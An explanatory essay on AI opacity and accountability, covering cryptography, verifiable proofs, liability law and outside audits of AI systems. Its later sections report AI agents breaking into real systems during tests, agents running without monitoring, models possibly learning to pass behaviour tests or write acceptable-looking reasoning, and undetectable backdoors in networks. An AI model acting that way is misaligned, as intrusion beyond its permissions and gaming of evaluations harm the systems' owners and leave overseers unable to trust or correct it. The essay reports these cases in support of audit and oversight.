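Suppose that after outsiders with the source code have tested a program for 10,000 hours, the next flaw takes another 10,000 hours to find. Now suppose the vendor closes the code, and everyone outside the company becomes ten times slower at finding flaws. The same 10,000 hours of outside testing then achieve only what 1,000 hours did with the code, so an attacker with the code would find the next flaw after about 1,000 hours. But attackers don't have the code either, so they are also ten times slower and need 10,000 hours, the same as before.

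Anderson did not think real systems were so balanced, and wanted people to argue about what upsets the balance in a given case. For example, vendors may be slow to fix flaws that only they know about, and volunteers may avoid the dull parts of a program.

Another of Anderson's calculations, from 2001, shows how defenders can test far more than an attacker and still lose. If a program has a million flaws, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find, an attacker who tests for 1,000 hours can expect to find one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours will find about 10,000, but there is only a 1% chance that the attacker's flaw is among them.

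That calculation assumes that people find flaws independently. The reports of 11 August suggest that people using similar AI tools may not, because the tools probably lead them to look in similar places. This would help defenders who search first, since they would be more likely to find the flaw that an attacker would find later. It would help attackers just as much if defenders were slow.

Searching for flaws also creates work for whoever has to check the reports. The PHP Foundation says that between 1 July and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 vulnerabilities and handled over 100 other reports that were mistaken, duplicated earlier ones or described faults the team could not reproduce. If a regulator made the loan vendor publish its tool, people might likewise make many claims about bias, and the public would benefit only if somebody had the time and skill to sort the valid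 claims from the rest.

Anderson's balance matters less for most questions about accountability. Publishing PHP's code helps attackers as well as defenders, because attackers can use its flaws against its users. When an applicant learns that a lender recorded two house moves by mistake, the same information usually helps no attacker. The lender therefore needs a specific argument about gaming before it can use the security engineers' case for closed systems.

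### Hard for every expert, so far

A claim that no expert can do something holds only for the experts, methods and machines of its time. In September 2026, Pimpale warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that public-key encryption depends on shaky mathematical assumptions that AI might overturn. This kind of encryption lets people publish the key for locking a message and keep the key for opening it secret. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) were more confident, writing in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that neural networks had not compromised any standardised building block of cryptography and that nobody expected them to.

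On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models in recent months. The statement does not name any algorithms, and the companies are not publishing their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, which are based on different mathematics.

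The companies write that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". An expert who called the affected cryptography unbreakable in 2025 would therefore have been reporting what people had discovered, and could have been wrong about the mathematics. As far as anyone knows, the weaknesses were once opaque to every expert, but they are now opaque only to people outside two companies and the US government.

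Until people replace the affected cryptography, the internet's security depends partly on a few organisations keeping their findings secret, which Kerckhoffs would have disliked. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to those findings and are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. They also point out that laboratories outside the United States are doing research.

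The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser made a similar argument the day before. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports caution about disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, but not slowing the research, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within a few laboratories or one country. She thinks confidence in a cipher should come from serious attempts to break it that have failed, and from its designers' ability to change it when an attempt succeeds. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in that confidence, but the argument is much older than the company.

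Schneier (2026) writes in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* that cryptographers also assume future breakthroughs when they design an algorithm, and that even a result that astonishes the field may be a long way from letting anyone read encrypted messages. AES, for example, scrambles data in ten rounds when it uses a 128-bit key, and researchers measure its safety margin by attacking versions with fewer rounds. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported a new attack of this kind, found with the help of an AI model, that did not affect the full cipher. The same work significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, but no production system was affected.

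The evidence that no expert can explain a particular AI system is usually far weaker than the evidence that a cipher is secure. Cryptographers publish their designs and invite strangers to attack them for years. If the vendor of the loan tool says no expert can state the tool's rule, it may mean that three of the vendor's own engineers tried for a week. A regulator should ask who tried, with what methods and access, and when.

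A regulator can also prepare for better methods. Spies are known to store encrypted messages they cannot read, hoping to read them in ten years. A regulator could similarly require a bank to keep the version of the network used to refuse each applicant, along with the inputs it received. If researchers learn in 2030 how to state such a network's rule, they could still find out why someone was refused in 2026.

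### Proving that a lottery was fair

Cryptography can also help an organisation prove something about a decision without disclosing everything behind it. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and six co-authors proposed this for automated decisions. A small lottery shows how it can work.

A housing office has one flat and ten applicants, numbered 0 to 9. It secretly picks a number, say 7, and publishes a commitment to it. A commitment is like a sealed envelope on a public table, because nobody can see what is inside and the office cannot change it. To make one, the office takes a long random string x and publishes

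c = H(7, x),

where H is a hash function, a public function that is easy to calculate but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. It must also be infeasible to find a different number and string that give the same c. The string matters because without it anybody could calculate H for all ten numbers and see which one matched.

Next, a notary rolls a ten-sided die in public and gets a 5. The winner is the applicant whose number is the last digit of 7 + 5, so applicant 2 gets the flat. The office reveals 7 and x, and anyone can calculate H(7, x) and compare it with c. The office could not have picked 7 to help applicant 2, because it did not know what the die would show. The notary could not have rigged the roll to help a particular applicant without knowing the 7. Unless they work together, the draw is fair if either of them chose at random.

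The office also has to commit to the numbered list of applicants, or it could give the number 2 to a friend afterwards. The rules have to treat a refusal to open the envelope as a breach, because otherwise an office that disliked the result could claim to have lost x.

Lotteries can go wrong even when nobody cheats. In 2011 the US State Department told some 22,000 people that they had won its visa lottery, then cancelled the results because, due to a programming error, over 90% of the winners had come from the first two days of applications. A commitment would not have prevented the error, but outsiders with the list and the program could have found it by repeating the draw.

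Sometimes the office cannot publish the list, for instance because it gives extra tickets to disabled people and should not reveal who they are. It can then use a zero-knowledge proof, which Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in the 1980s.

Suppose an inspector who cannot tell red from green wants to know whether two otherwise identical balls have different colours. The inspector hides the balls behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. A clerk who can see the colours then says whether the balls were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, the clerk could only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1 in 1,048,576. After 20 right answers, the inspector can be almost certain that the colours differ, but still does not know which ball is red. The inspector could have written the same record of right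 answers without the clerk, because the inspector always knew whether the balls had been swapped. Cryptographers call a proof "zero knowledge", meaning that it reveals only that the claim is true, if the person checking it could have produced a record just like the real one alone.

Real proofs replace the balls with calculations on commitments. The housing office could commit to its list, its ticket numbers and its rule, and then prove that applying the rule to that list produced the announced winner. Kroll and his co-authors call the result procedural regularity, meaning that the office fixed its rule in advance and applied it to everyone. If a court later orders the office to open the commitment, the judge can be sure of seeing the rule the office used.

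The developer of COMPAS could have committed to its formula in the same way and proved that Loomis's scores came from it. The developer could also have proved to Loomis how much his scores would have changed if he had been a woman, without revealing any other weight. In the actual case, nobody in the courtroom could say how the program used gender.

These proofs do not show that the rule is fair or that the data are accurate. If the housing office recorded one child for an applicant who has three, it could still produce a valid proof. An applicant who lost would also not learn from the proof why the office gives more tickets for a disability than for an overcrowded home, and officials have to explain that themselves.

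### Proofs that a computer can check

Engineers can prove how a program behaves without understanding everything about it. Kroll describes how engineers of aircraft and power plants begin with invariants, properties that must always hold. For example, if a plane must always respond when the pilot moves a control, its designers may fit several motors to the same flap in case one fails.

Formal verification proves such properties mathematically. Somebody states the property as a theorem about the program and writes a proof, and a fairly small checking program confirms every step. The repaired OpenSSL feature is a simple example. Let L be the real length of a message and n the length the sender claims. The property to prove is that the program never sends back more than L characters.

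- If n is greater than L, the program discards the message and sends back nothing, which is no more than L.
- If n is not greater than L, it sends back n characters, which is also no more than L.

There are no other cases, so the property holds for every possible message. Tests would have covered only the messages someone thought to try.

Proofs about real software can take a great deal of labor. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. The seL4 team proved that its code did everything in a detailed specification. A narrower proof might show only that no input up to a set size can crash a program with a memory error. AI systems that can write such proofs may make them practical for ordinary software.

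Computer-checked proofs also let people use an AI system's work without trusting the system. A bank that cannot follow the system's reasoning or judge its reliability can still run the checker. It then relies on the checker and on whoever decided what the theorem should state.

*some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, compares how hard it is to verify the two attacks that Anthropic published in July. Anyone can confirm the attack on HAWK by running the code for a few hours and seeing whether it recovers the keys of a weaker version of the scheme. The attack on AES is harder to confirm because it is a subtler gain in speed. A formal proof can help, but its value depends heavily on how the theorem is worded, and it often takes a human expert to notice that the wording is wrong.

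The vendor might prove that changing the place of birth on a form never changes the loan tool's score. Even if the theorem is true and the checker accepts it, the tool may still penalise immigrants through their postcodes. A better theorem would have to define unfair treatment by postcode, and people disagree about that. A theorem would be even harder to write for a language model that judges how reliable a covering letter sounds, because nobody has a mathematical definition of sounding reliable.

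A proof about a program also assumes that the hardware works, so it does not rule out a cosmic ray flipping a bit. It covers only the verified version, which may not be the one the bank installed.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove that a neural network can have hidden properties that no efficient inspection will find, even if the inspector can see every weight. The proof covers a restricted class of networks and relies on standard cryptographic assumptions. A regulator who suspects that a vendor has tampered with its tool therefore cannot rely on the finished weights alone, and needs evidence of how the vendor trained it.

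## Liability and who must prove what

When an AI system injures someone, people usually want to know who is to blame and who will pay. *(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, treats these as separate questions. They require different information, and answering one does not answer the other.

Suppose a company sells an insulin pump in which a neural network chooses every dose. The pump gives a patient three times as much insulin as she needs, and she has a seizure and breaks her wrist. We can fairly blame an engineer at the company only if we know what the engineer knew, or should have known, and could have done about it. To make the company pay, a court may only need to know that the pump caused the injury and that the law makes manufacturers liable for such injuries. The company might then have to pay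 even though everyone who worked on the pump was careful. An engineer who hides a dangerous flaw deserves blame even if the flaw never hurts anyone, but nobody would then have a claim for compensation.

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) makes a similar distinction and argues that compensation should not have to wait for blame. So many people contribute to a machine learning system that it is often hard to tell who is at fault when it fails. If victims could recover money only from someone blameworthy, they would often bear the cost of harms that others attributed to bad luck. The paper therefore supports making whoever is best placed to prevent the harm pay for it, which also gives them a reason to take great care.

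### What an injured person has to prove

*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) sets out the main legal routes to compensation. Under fault-based liability, Marta would have to prove that the company injured her intentionally or through negligence, meaning it took less care than a reasonable company would have in designing, testing or monitoring the pump. Under strict liability, people who use something dangerous for their own purposes pay for the harm it causes, however careful they were. German law applies this rule to keepers of cars. Product liability in the EU is a form of strict liability in which the victim still has to prove a defect. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, whether or not anyone was careless in making it.

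Marta also has to prove causation. In a negligence claim, for instance, she has to show that she would not have been injured if the company had taken proper care.

Fernández Llorca and colleagues examine how hard it would be for people injured by cleaning robots, delivery drones and classroom robots to prove their case. They assume that the defendant hands over its documentation, training data and logs, which is the best case for the victim. Even then, an expert may struggle to prove fault or a defect. A trained network learns correlations that may not reflect causes. It can fail when conditions differ slightly from those in its training data, and some systems keep changing as they learn.

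Marta may still be able to prove causation without anyone explaining the network. Suppose the company sent a software update to 100,000 users but not to another 100,000 similar users. Over the next year, 30 people in the updated group have severe overdoses, compared with 10 in the other group. About 20 of the 30 overdoses are then probably due to the update, so the chance that it caused any particular one is about two in three. Courts have reasoned this way about illnesses linked to drugs and chemicals. However, the figures would not show that the company was careless, and the company may be the only one that has them.

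### Intent and foresight

*The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) argues that some of the most common tests in American law may stop working when nobody understands the AI. Even by experimenting on the finished system, nobody can find out how a strong black box reached a decision, which information settled it, or which kinds of information mattered most. With a weak black box, experts can use such experiments to rank the inputs roughly by importance.

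Many laws require intent. Suppose a trader tells an AI program to maximise profit, and the program manipulates the market in a way the trader never imagined. The program has no intentions in the legal sense and the trader did not intend the manipulation, so the trader may escape the most serious penalties. Bathaee has a similar concern about judges who use risk scores, as in Loomis's case, because people who challenge discrimination under the US Constitution generally must prove that an official intended to discriminate.

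Opacity can also hurt the person who uses the AI. In another of Bathaee's examples, an investment fund lets an AI choose which securities to buy, and one of the companies the fund invests in has lied about a research project. To win a fraud claim, the fund must show that it relied on the lie. The fund may be able to show that the AI received figures that depended on the project, but not that those figures affected the AI's decision.

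Negligence law requires that a reasonable person could have foreseen the harm. Bathaee argues that if even a system's creator cannot foresee what it will do, no reasonable person could. In an essay on tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, Huberman warns that nobody may be able to trace an injury from a learning machine to wrongful conduct by its designer, manufacturer or user.

Both parts of this argument seem too pessimistic about Marta's case. An engineer who has the pump can change one reading, run the network again and see whether the dose changes, as a clerk can with the loan tool. By Bathaee's definitions, nearly every network that experts can rerun is therefore a weak black box at most. Bathaee accepts that the two categories are idealisations and points out that experts need a snapshot of the system as it was when it made the decision. If the company has overwritten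 that version, the snapshot is missing because of the company's record-keeping, not because neural networks are hard to understand.

Courts often ask only whether someone could have foreseen the general kind of harm. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), telephone engineers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole under a tent, surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an unforeseeable explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords held the engineers' employer liable because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could play with them. The pump company can foresee that an insulin pump might deliver too much insulin, and by the same reasoning it does not have to foresee which readings will make the network triple a dose.

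Intent is harder to replace in this way. A trader who had no idea that the program might manipulate the market lacked the intent to do so, and it seems right not to convict them of a crime that requires it. But courts can treat people as knowing something if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided finding out. Bathaee gives the example of a trader whose AI keeps placing and then cancelling orders, which is a common sign of manipulation. A trader who notices this and chooses not to investigate has a much weaker defense.

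### When using an unexplained system is negligent

If nobody can predict what a system will do, a court can ask why the company released it. Bathaee's proposal relies on this question. When a human makes the final decision, courts would ask whether it was reasonable for that person to rely on an AI they could not understand. When the AI acts alone, courts would ask whether its creator or user was negligent in testing or deploying it, what limits they placed on it, and how closely they monitored it.

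Bathaee compares the AI to an employee. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that if a tavern's servant sold a customer bad wine that made him ill, the customer could sue the master, because the master had in effect told the servant to sell wine to everyone. American law also holds employers liable for carelessly hiring, training or supervising someone. In both cases, an injured customer can win without knowing what the servant was thinking.

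Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, objects to calling AI "autonomous" and "unexplainable" when assessing whether tort law still works. AI harms people through applications that other people have chosen to build and use. For Kim, the main difficulty is that so many people's conduct contributes to an injury. Tschider, in *Humans Outside the Loop*, also stresses that people select the data, design the decisions, and train, test and tune the system, although the law offers few remedies when the result is unsafe. Kroll similarly considers it malpractice not to check what a model has learned.

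Using an unexplained system is not necessarily negligent. If the pump company had tested its pump well enough, it could point to its clinical trials, as could the makers of the unexplained drugs that Chesterman mentions.

An American judge, Learned Hand, suggested a way to decide what is enough in 1947. Someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution for which

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. Courts rarely do the sum, but it shows what they have to weigh up.

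Suppose clinical trials cost €1,000 per patient, the company expects to sell 100,000 pumps, and an overdose causes €150,000 of harm. A trial with 600 patients costs €600,000 and has a 95% chance of revealing a flaw that affects one patient in 200. Such a flaw would injure 500 customers and cause €75 million of harm. Even if the company thought its pump had only a 10% chance of having such a flaw, the trial would prevent about €7 million of expected harm, so skipping it would be negligent.

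Now suppose the flaw affects only one patient in 20,000. For the same chance of finding it, the company would need a trial with 60,000 patients, costing €60 million. The flaw would injure about five customers and cause €750,000 of harm. The company could reasonably decide not to run that trial, so the injured customers would probably lose a negligence claim.

Under strict liability, the company would have to pay the people harmed. Bathaee opposes this as a general rule for AI and would consider it only in the most dangerous settings. Bathaee argues that developers cannot take precautions or buy suitable insurance against harm they cannot predict, and that the risk of ruinous claims would keep small companies out of the market.

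An insurer does not need to know why a network fails if it knows roughly how often it fails. In the example, adding €7.50 to the price of each pump would cover all five injuries. A company that had to pay for the injuries would also have a reason to keep looking for cheaper ways to prevent them, or to stop selling the pump if it could not afford the claims. The concern about small companies is still reasonable, especially for a new product with no accident record.

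### The Post Office and the presumption that computers work

The rules of proof can do great damage even when software is not especially hard to understand. From 1999 the British Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system built by a company that became part of Fujitsu. Horizon often showed money missing from branches. The Post Office demanded that the subpostmasters who ran these branches make up the shortfalls, and prosecuted many for theft, fraud or false accounting. By 2015, British courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures.

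Horizon was ordinary software with ordinary faults. Fujitsu's engineers kept records of the faults and could change branch accounts remotely, but subpostmasters could see neither the records nor the changes. Several recalled helpline staff telling them that nobody else had the problem.

English law made this relative opacity worse. Until 1999, prosecutors who relied on a computer's records had to show that it had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, had recommended dropping this requirement, partly because it thought most computer errors were obvious or caused by data entry mistakes. After Parliament dropped it, courts returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. A subpostmaster who wanted to challenge Horizon therefore needed evidence of faults, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of it.

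Seema Misra, who ran a post office in Surrey, stood trial in October 2010, accused of stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for more information about Horizon. That year, Post Office and Fujitsu staff had discussed a fault that caused errors in the accounts of about 60 branches, and the notes of one meeting included a warning that news of it could affect court cases, but nobody told the defence. The jury convicted Misra, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. The fault may not have affected her branch, but knowing about it would have helped her lawyers challenge the presumption that Horizon worked.

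In a civil case brought by more than 500 subpostmasters, a High Court judge found in 2019 that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, including Misra's, and observed that the Post Office had in effect made defendants prove that no money was missing. In 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing most of the remaining convictions.

That law did not change the presumption. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice invited evidence on how criminal courts should treat material produced by software. The barrister Paul Marshall and several computer scientists have proposed requiring anyone who relies on a computer's records to disclose the system's known faults at the start. This would have helped Misra a great deal, but it would help less with a trained network, whose owner may have no record of its faults because nobody has looked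 for them.

### Disclosure and presumptions in the EU

EU countries have had strict liability for defective products since the 1980s. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces the old rules for products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026, and counts software as a product. According to its preamble, this includes AI systems, even if customers only use them online.

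Marta still has to prove the defect, her injury and the causal link between them, but the directive helps her in several ways. Article 9 deals with relative opacity. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting who may read a document. It can also order the company to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand. According to the preamble, the company may have to create new documents by compiling the evidence it has.

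If the company does not disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the pump was defective. A company therefore can't protect itself by hiding a bad test result and arguing that Marta has proved nothing. The court must also presume a defect if the pump did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury. This includes failing to keep legally required logs, so a company may lose its case because it never recorded the evidence.

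Article 10 also covers evidence that is available but too complex for the victim to use. Even after disclosure, Marta may find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. If so, she only has to show that the defect or the link is likely, and the court must then presume it. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of a complex technology. Marta has to argue that her difficulties are excessive, but she does not have to explain how the AI works or why that makes her case harder.

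Countries differ in how sure their courts normally have to be. Suppose a court normally has to be about 90% sure, and the comparison between updated and older pumps makes it about 67% likely that the update caused the overdose. Marta would normally lose, but if the court accepts that she faces excessive difficulties in proving the link, she should win on this point unless the company can disprove it. The directive contains no percentages, so courts will have to decide what "likely" means.

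The company might disprove the link with logs showing that Marta entered a large meal and then didn't eat it. If even its own engineers can't explain the overdose, it will have little evidence to offer. When no expert can explain an overdose, the party that has to explain it will usually lose. That is Marta before the presumption applies and the company afterwards. This presumption is almost the reverse of the one in the Horizon trials, where the court presumed that the machine was right.

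The presumption will not help everyone. Someone with a single unexplained accident and no figures about other users may be unable to show that a defect is even likely.

The directive also helps when several companies share responsibility. If the pump company bought its network from another firm and the network was defective, Marta can claim the full amount from either company. She does not need to find out whose engineers made the mistake, and the companies can argue afterwards about how to divide the cost.

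### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Under the development risk defence in Article 11, a company does not have to pay if it proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The relevant period includes the time when the product was within the manufacturer's control, which lasts as long as the company can send it updates.

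The 1985 directive contained a similar defence. The main judgment on whose knowledge counts is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). Under British law, the defence depended on whether a producer of similar products might be expected to have discovered the defect. The European Commission thought that this turned strict liability into negligence, because a producer could point to the usual precautions in its industry. The Court dismissed the complaint, since no British court had yet read the law that way. But it held that a producer has to consider the most advanced knowledge available, regardless of its industry's standards or what it actually knew.

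The Court added that the knowledge must have been accessible. Its Advocate General, who advises the judges, had given the example of research published only in Chinese in a local journal in Manchuria, which a European producer could hardly have known about. A rival laboratory's secret method for testing networks would probably not count either, but a published method would, even if the pump company had never heard of it. As AI tools get better at finding faults in software, a company that does not use a widely available one may find it hard to argue that nobody could have discovered the fault.

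The defence depends on whether a defect could have been discovered, which does not require explaining it. Even if no expert can say why the network triples some doses, a clinical trial could still reveal that it does. A company therefore cannot use the defence merely because its network is opaque to all experts. The test also differs from the one for negligence. It would be reasonable not to spend €60 million looking for the flaw that affects one patient in 20,000, but the company would probably still have to pay because existing methods could have found it.

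Courts may find it harder to decide cases about a danger that developers know of in general but cannot locate. Developers know that neural networks sometimes react badly to unusual inputs, but nobody may know which inputs will cause trouble in a particular network. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English judge considered a similar problem. Doctors had known that some donated blood carried hepatitis C, but at first could not tell which bags were infected. The judge held that the defence did not apply once the risk was known. If courts took the same view of neural networks, the defence would rarely help their makers. The preamble to the new directive supports this view. It says that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

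Countries that already exclude the defence can keep doing so if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. Under the old directive, Finland and Luxembourg excluded it entirely, and Spain excluded it for food and medicines. A country can also introduce a new exclusion for specific kinds of product if this is proportionate and in the public interest.

Countries have to bring the directive into national law by the same date, and not all of them were ready. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that Austria had consulted on a draft until 12 November, but the government had not yet put a bill before parliament. People generally cannot sue a private company under a directive alone, so Austrians may have to wait for the full benefit of the new rules.

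### One overdose in three versions

Suppose something distorted the signal from Marta's glucose sensor, and the network responded by tripling her insulin dose. Her chances of holding the company liable would depend on what the company knew, or could have found out, about the flaw.

In one version, the cause was a common painkiller, and the company's engineers had seen the problem in a trial and kept quiet. In another, the cause was the same painkiller, but the company had never tested the pump on people who take it, although careful manufacturers do. In the last version, Marta was among the first people to catch a new virus, and no scientist yet knew that it affected glucose sensors.

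| What people could know | Claim based on fault | EU product liability | Strict liability without a defect requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company knew | Marta wins if she can get the trial results. | She wins, and hiding the results would only make the company's position worse. | She wins. |
| Ordinary testing would have revealed it | She probably wins if an expert can show what a careful company would have tested. | She wins if she can prove the defect or the court presumes it. | She wins. |
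| Nobody could have discovered it | She probably loses. | She probably loses, unless her country excludes the development risk defence. | She wins. |

If the company knew about the problem and kept silent, Marta faces what Müller calls shallow opacity, and she mostly needs disclosure. The trial results would also show who deserves blame. For example, if the engineers had reported the problem and a manager had overruled them, the manager would be much more to blame than the engineers. Under product liability, the company would owe Marta the same compensation either way.

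If the company skipped ordinary testing that would have revealed the flaw, no document will show that it knew about the flaw. The negligence claim depends on an expert who can say which tests the company should have run. Nobody has to explain how the network works internally to point out that the company never tested it with a common painkiller.

In the version with the virus, Marta's lawyer could instead argue that the pump was defective because it had no independent limit on doses, or no alarm for strange readings. Even if nobody could have known about the virus, the company could have discovered this defect, because everybody knows that sensors sometimes fail. If the pump already had sensible limits and Marta's dose fell within them, this argument would be much weaker, and a court might decide that the pump was not defective.

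The company's defence would weaken once the problem was known and could be fixed. Suppose researchers publish the virus's effect on sensors in May, and the company could send out a corrected version by June. A patient who has the same accident in August would have a much better case than Marta, whose accident was in March.

### Harm that the EU rules leave out

The loan applicant the bank turned down cannot use any of these rules. The European Union's directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work. According to its preamble, discrimination, invasions of privacy and purely financial losses are not enough on their own for a claim under it. The applicant could still claim under other laws, such as discrimination or data protection law, but without the directive's help with proof.

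In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim proved that a company had broken certain duties of care, courts could also have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law.

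In October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to bring it back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Socialist and Green members wanted AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. The Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. But the Act does not fully solve the loan applicant's problem, because it mainly regulates how companies build and use AI and does not give victims a claim for compensation.

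Harm during testing is another gap. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents with AI agents have raised the question of who is responsible before a product is on sale. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Under the EU's product liability directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, so a developer might escape liability for harm a model causes during testing. The Dutch Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak wants a liability law that also covers testing and development. Until there is one, people harmed in the EU by a model under test may have to prove under national law that the developer was at fault, using whatever evidence their own courts let them obtain.

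## Audit and what an outside examiner can establish

In an audit, someone from outside a company tests a claim about its AI system or conduct and reports whether the evidence supports it. An auditor can examine a system earlier than a court, which usually does so after the system has harmed somebody. Auditors can also find problems that no single applicant or patient would notice.

If the vendor of the loan tool claims that the tool is fair, nobody can test the claim until the vendor says what would count against it. A better claim would be that the tool's refusal rate for foreign-born applicants is at most one percentage point higher than for native-born applicants with the same income and repayment history. An auditor with enough of the bank's records could check that within days. The first claim was untestable only because it was vague, not because of secrecy or the network's complexity.

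*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of their systems are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Developers of the most advanced models can't always fix this by rewording their claims, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. This opacity extends to all experts, and it obstructs an audit before anyone has asked for access. Cotra concludes that outside investigators should form hypotheses and look for evidence, as scientists do, instead of concentrating on the companies' claims.

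That seems right for claims about risk. But companies also make plainer claims about their own conduct, such as saying they monitor the AI agents their staff use. An auditor can check these claims now if the company cooperates.

### What each kind of access can show

The best-known case for deeper access is *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, which Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and many co-authors published in 2024. They argued that auditors with only black-box access will miss serious problems and also need white-box access and "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how the company built and tested the system, such as source code, training data and the company's own test results. Grey-box access, which lies between black-box and white-box access, gives a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next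 words. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the same levels of access.

| Access | What an auditor of the loan tool could establish | What could remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Whether two forms that differ in one entry get different scores | How the tool treats combinations that nobody tried |
| White-box | Which entries would change a given applicant's score most, and which weights are unusually large | The general rule that the tool has learned |
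| Documents and staff | Which data the vendor used, which tests it ran and who approved the release | Effects that nobody at the vendor tested or wrote down |

Suppose the form has a field for the applicant's employer, with 10,000 possible codes, and an accident in the training data makes the tool refuse everyone who works for one small firm. If a black-box auditor submits 3,000 random forms, there is a 74% chance that none includes that firm's code. An auditor with access to the weights can list the 10,000 numbers through which employer codes enter the network and test any that stand out.

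The black-box auditor could find the firm too, by submitting one form for each employer. But if the tool refuses only people at that firm who live in one particular postal district out of 10,000, there are 100 million combinations of employer and district to try. White-box access also helps less in this case, because the network may have spread the combination over many units. The vendor can provide access by handing over the weights, but it may have no better idea than the auditor how to find the combination.

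White-box access also greatly reduces the computation some tests need. To learn how slightly changing each of 500 numerical inputs would affect one applicant's score, a black-box auditor has to run the tool 501 times. An auditor with the weights can calculate all 500 effects at once, using about as much computation as a few runs. Auditors of language models can use the same kind of calculation to search for prompts that cause unwanted outputs. They can also briefly retrain a copy of the model to see whether it can still produce dangerous information that it normally refuses to give.

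Companies worry that auditors will leak the weights. Casper and co-authors suggest that auditors could work on the company's premises, or use an interface that runs their analyses on the weights without letting them copy anything.

Sometimes a black-box audit fails because the auditor runs out of hard enough tests. In its *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5*, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reports that it gave Anthropic's new model 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model completed some that had defeated every public model METR had previously evaluated. METR could therefore report what the model could do, but could not set an upper limit on its abilities, and said that doing so through testing alone would require more hard tasks. It still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects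 lasting several weeks, partly because of background information and a small amount of evidence from Anthropic. Access to the weights might not have helped much, since nobody can tell from them how difficult a task a model can manage.

An examiner can learn things from documents and staff that no test of the finished model would reveal. METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk that a model might sabotage the company's work. It received the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal team, and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. Anthropic has since disclosed several lapses in its procedures. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) lists some of them, including running unrestricted agents without monitoring and letting the grading process in training see the models' written reasoning. The second lapse matters to auditors because a model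 that earns better grades for acceptable-looking reasoning may learn to write such reasoning regardless of what it then does.

An audit may also uncover something the company did not know. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, because a mistake had left the tests connected to the internet. It had found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company discovered in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, that the scan had missed another set of tests with internet access, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic had held the evidence for months, so the incident was opaque to the company only because nobody had looked for it in those transcripts.

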